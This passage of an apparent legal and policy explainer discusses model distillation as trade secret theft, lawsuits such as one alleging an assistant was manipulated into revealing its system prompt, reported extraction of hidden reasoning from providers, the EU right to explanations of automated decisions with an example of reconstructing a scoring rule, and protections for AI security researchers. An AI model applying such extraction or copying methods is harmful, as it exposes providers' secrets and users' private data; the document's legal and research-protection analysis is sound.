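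The case for calling it theft relies on scale and deception. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a defendant used software to collect more than 43 million life insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could request a quote, but a US appeals court allowed a trade secret claim because the defendant might have taken a large enough part of the database behind the quotes. After a second trial, the court upheld a finding of misappropriation in 2024. US law also lists "misrepresentation" among the improper means of acquiring a trade secret, which could cover opening thousands of accounts under false names.

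Sokhansanj replies that *Compulife* concerned a proprietary database and alleged copying of code. That is a fair distinction for ordinary answers, since a surrogate trained on them doesn't contain the provider's files. But he adds that the case would be different if copiers obtained full hidden reasoning, and in July 2026 he saw no evidence of this. That exception is no longer hypothetical, because in the same month Panfilov and colleagues recovered hidden reasoning from three providers, and OpenAI stopped an organised attempt to do the same.

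A provider suing over the copying of hidden reasoning would still have to show that it took reasonable steps to keep that reasoning secret. Encrypting the text would help. The defendant might reply that Green reported the weakness in May and the providers left it open for weeks. An extraction test and a record of quick repairs could therefore be useful evidence in a trade secret case as well as a privacy case.

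His argument that DeepSeek had copied relatively little is also weaker now. It relied on Anthropic's February figures, and the campaign Anthropic described in September was about 80 times as large, though its size doesn't show how much DeepSeek's models improved.

### Lawsuits and bills

Courts have had few chances to settle these questions. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs an AI assistant for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical. It alleged that someone at Pathway had used another person's medical credentials to get access and then manipulated the assistant into revealing its system prompt. The complaint combined trade secret, computer misuse and contract claims. Sokhansanj mentions a recent suit with a trade secret claim based on such manipulation. Observers found the claim highly questionable, and the suit settled before a ruling on the merits.

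The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April 2026, but supporters will have to reintroduce the bill if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027. It would allow sanctions against foreign companies involved in such copying. Sokhansanj thinks sanctions may punish copying better than they stop it. He is more worried about proposals to treat distillation itself as trade secret theft under existing criminal and sanctions laws, because private companies might then use the same definition against ordinary competitors.

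A legal victory would also have practical limits. An American court can order damages, but a foreign company with no American assets may not pay, and a judgment cannot remove copies of a surrogate that people have already downloaded.

### When a company has to explain its model

Trade secrecy doesn't entitle a company to refuse every question about its model. The Court of Justice addressed this in February 2025 in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated check rated her as not creditworthy enough. When she asked how this result had been produced, Dun & Bradstreet relied on trade secrecy.

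The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data. A complicated formula isn't enough, because an ordinary person can't understand it. The company might instead explain how different personal data would have changed the outcome. If the company believes an answer would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on such requests where trade secrets are at stake.

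This right applies to automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, so it wouldn't require the pharmacy to publish its chatbot's weights. It would matter if the pharmacy let software decide which customers may pay later.

Explanations can help someone copy a simple model. Suppose the pharmacy's software weights ten facts about a customer, adds them up and refuses anyone whose total is below zero. If the pharmacy tells a refused customer that an income of €2,400 would have been just enough, it reveals a set of facts for which the total is exactly zero, which gives one equation for the unknown weights. With ten independent explanations, a group of refused customers could work out the whole decision rule by comparing letters. An approximate answer, such as "between €2,000 and €3,000", would reveal less and still show the customer what to change. If the pharmacy thinks even this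 reveals too much, it should take the explanation to the regulator or court.

### Protection for researchers

People who test a model for leaks do much of what attackers do. They send thousands of strange requests, open several accounts and try to make the model repeat private text. A provider could ban or sue them, even though much of the evidence about leaks comes from their work.

US law only partly protects researchers. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring computer misuse charges over good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it is unclear how far it covers tests for problems such as bias. In 2024, the US government declined to exempt AI research from the law against bypassing copyright protections.

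That same year, a group led by the researcher Shayne Longpre proposed that AI companies promise not to sue people who follow agreed rules for testing and disclosure, and to protect these researchers' accounts from bans. Independent reviewers would select the researchers whose accounts are protected, so that a company couldn't choose only friendly ones. The EU's code of practice includes a narrower version. Providers that sign it agree to give some outside evaluators free access and not to retaliate over good-faith testing, provided that the evaluators handle user data carefully and follow the rules for reporting weaknesses.

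Someone trying to copy a model could pose as a researcher, so the protection needs conditions. A provider could ask researchers to register their accounts, keep to a query budget and agree not to train a competing product on the answers. Testing whether a model can be copied requires training a surrogate, so the agreement should allow this and require the tester to delete the surrogate afterwards. Registration also helps the provider's investigators distinguish a test from a real campaign, although a test of the detection team has to be kept secret from that team.

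A provider's promise not to enforce its own rights does not bind anyone else. When Panfilov and colleagues decoded reasoning from public logs, they found passwords and addresses belonging to people who had made no agreement with them. Under the GDPR, a researcher who collects such data can become responsible for protecting it, whatever the provider has promised. Researchers should therefore use invented records where they can and, if they find real ones, keep only what they need to prove the fault. Portugal's 2025 protection for security researchers similarly requires them to delete, within ten days of the repair, any data they obtained.
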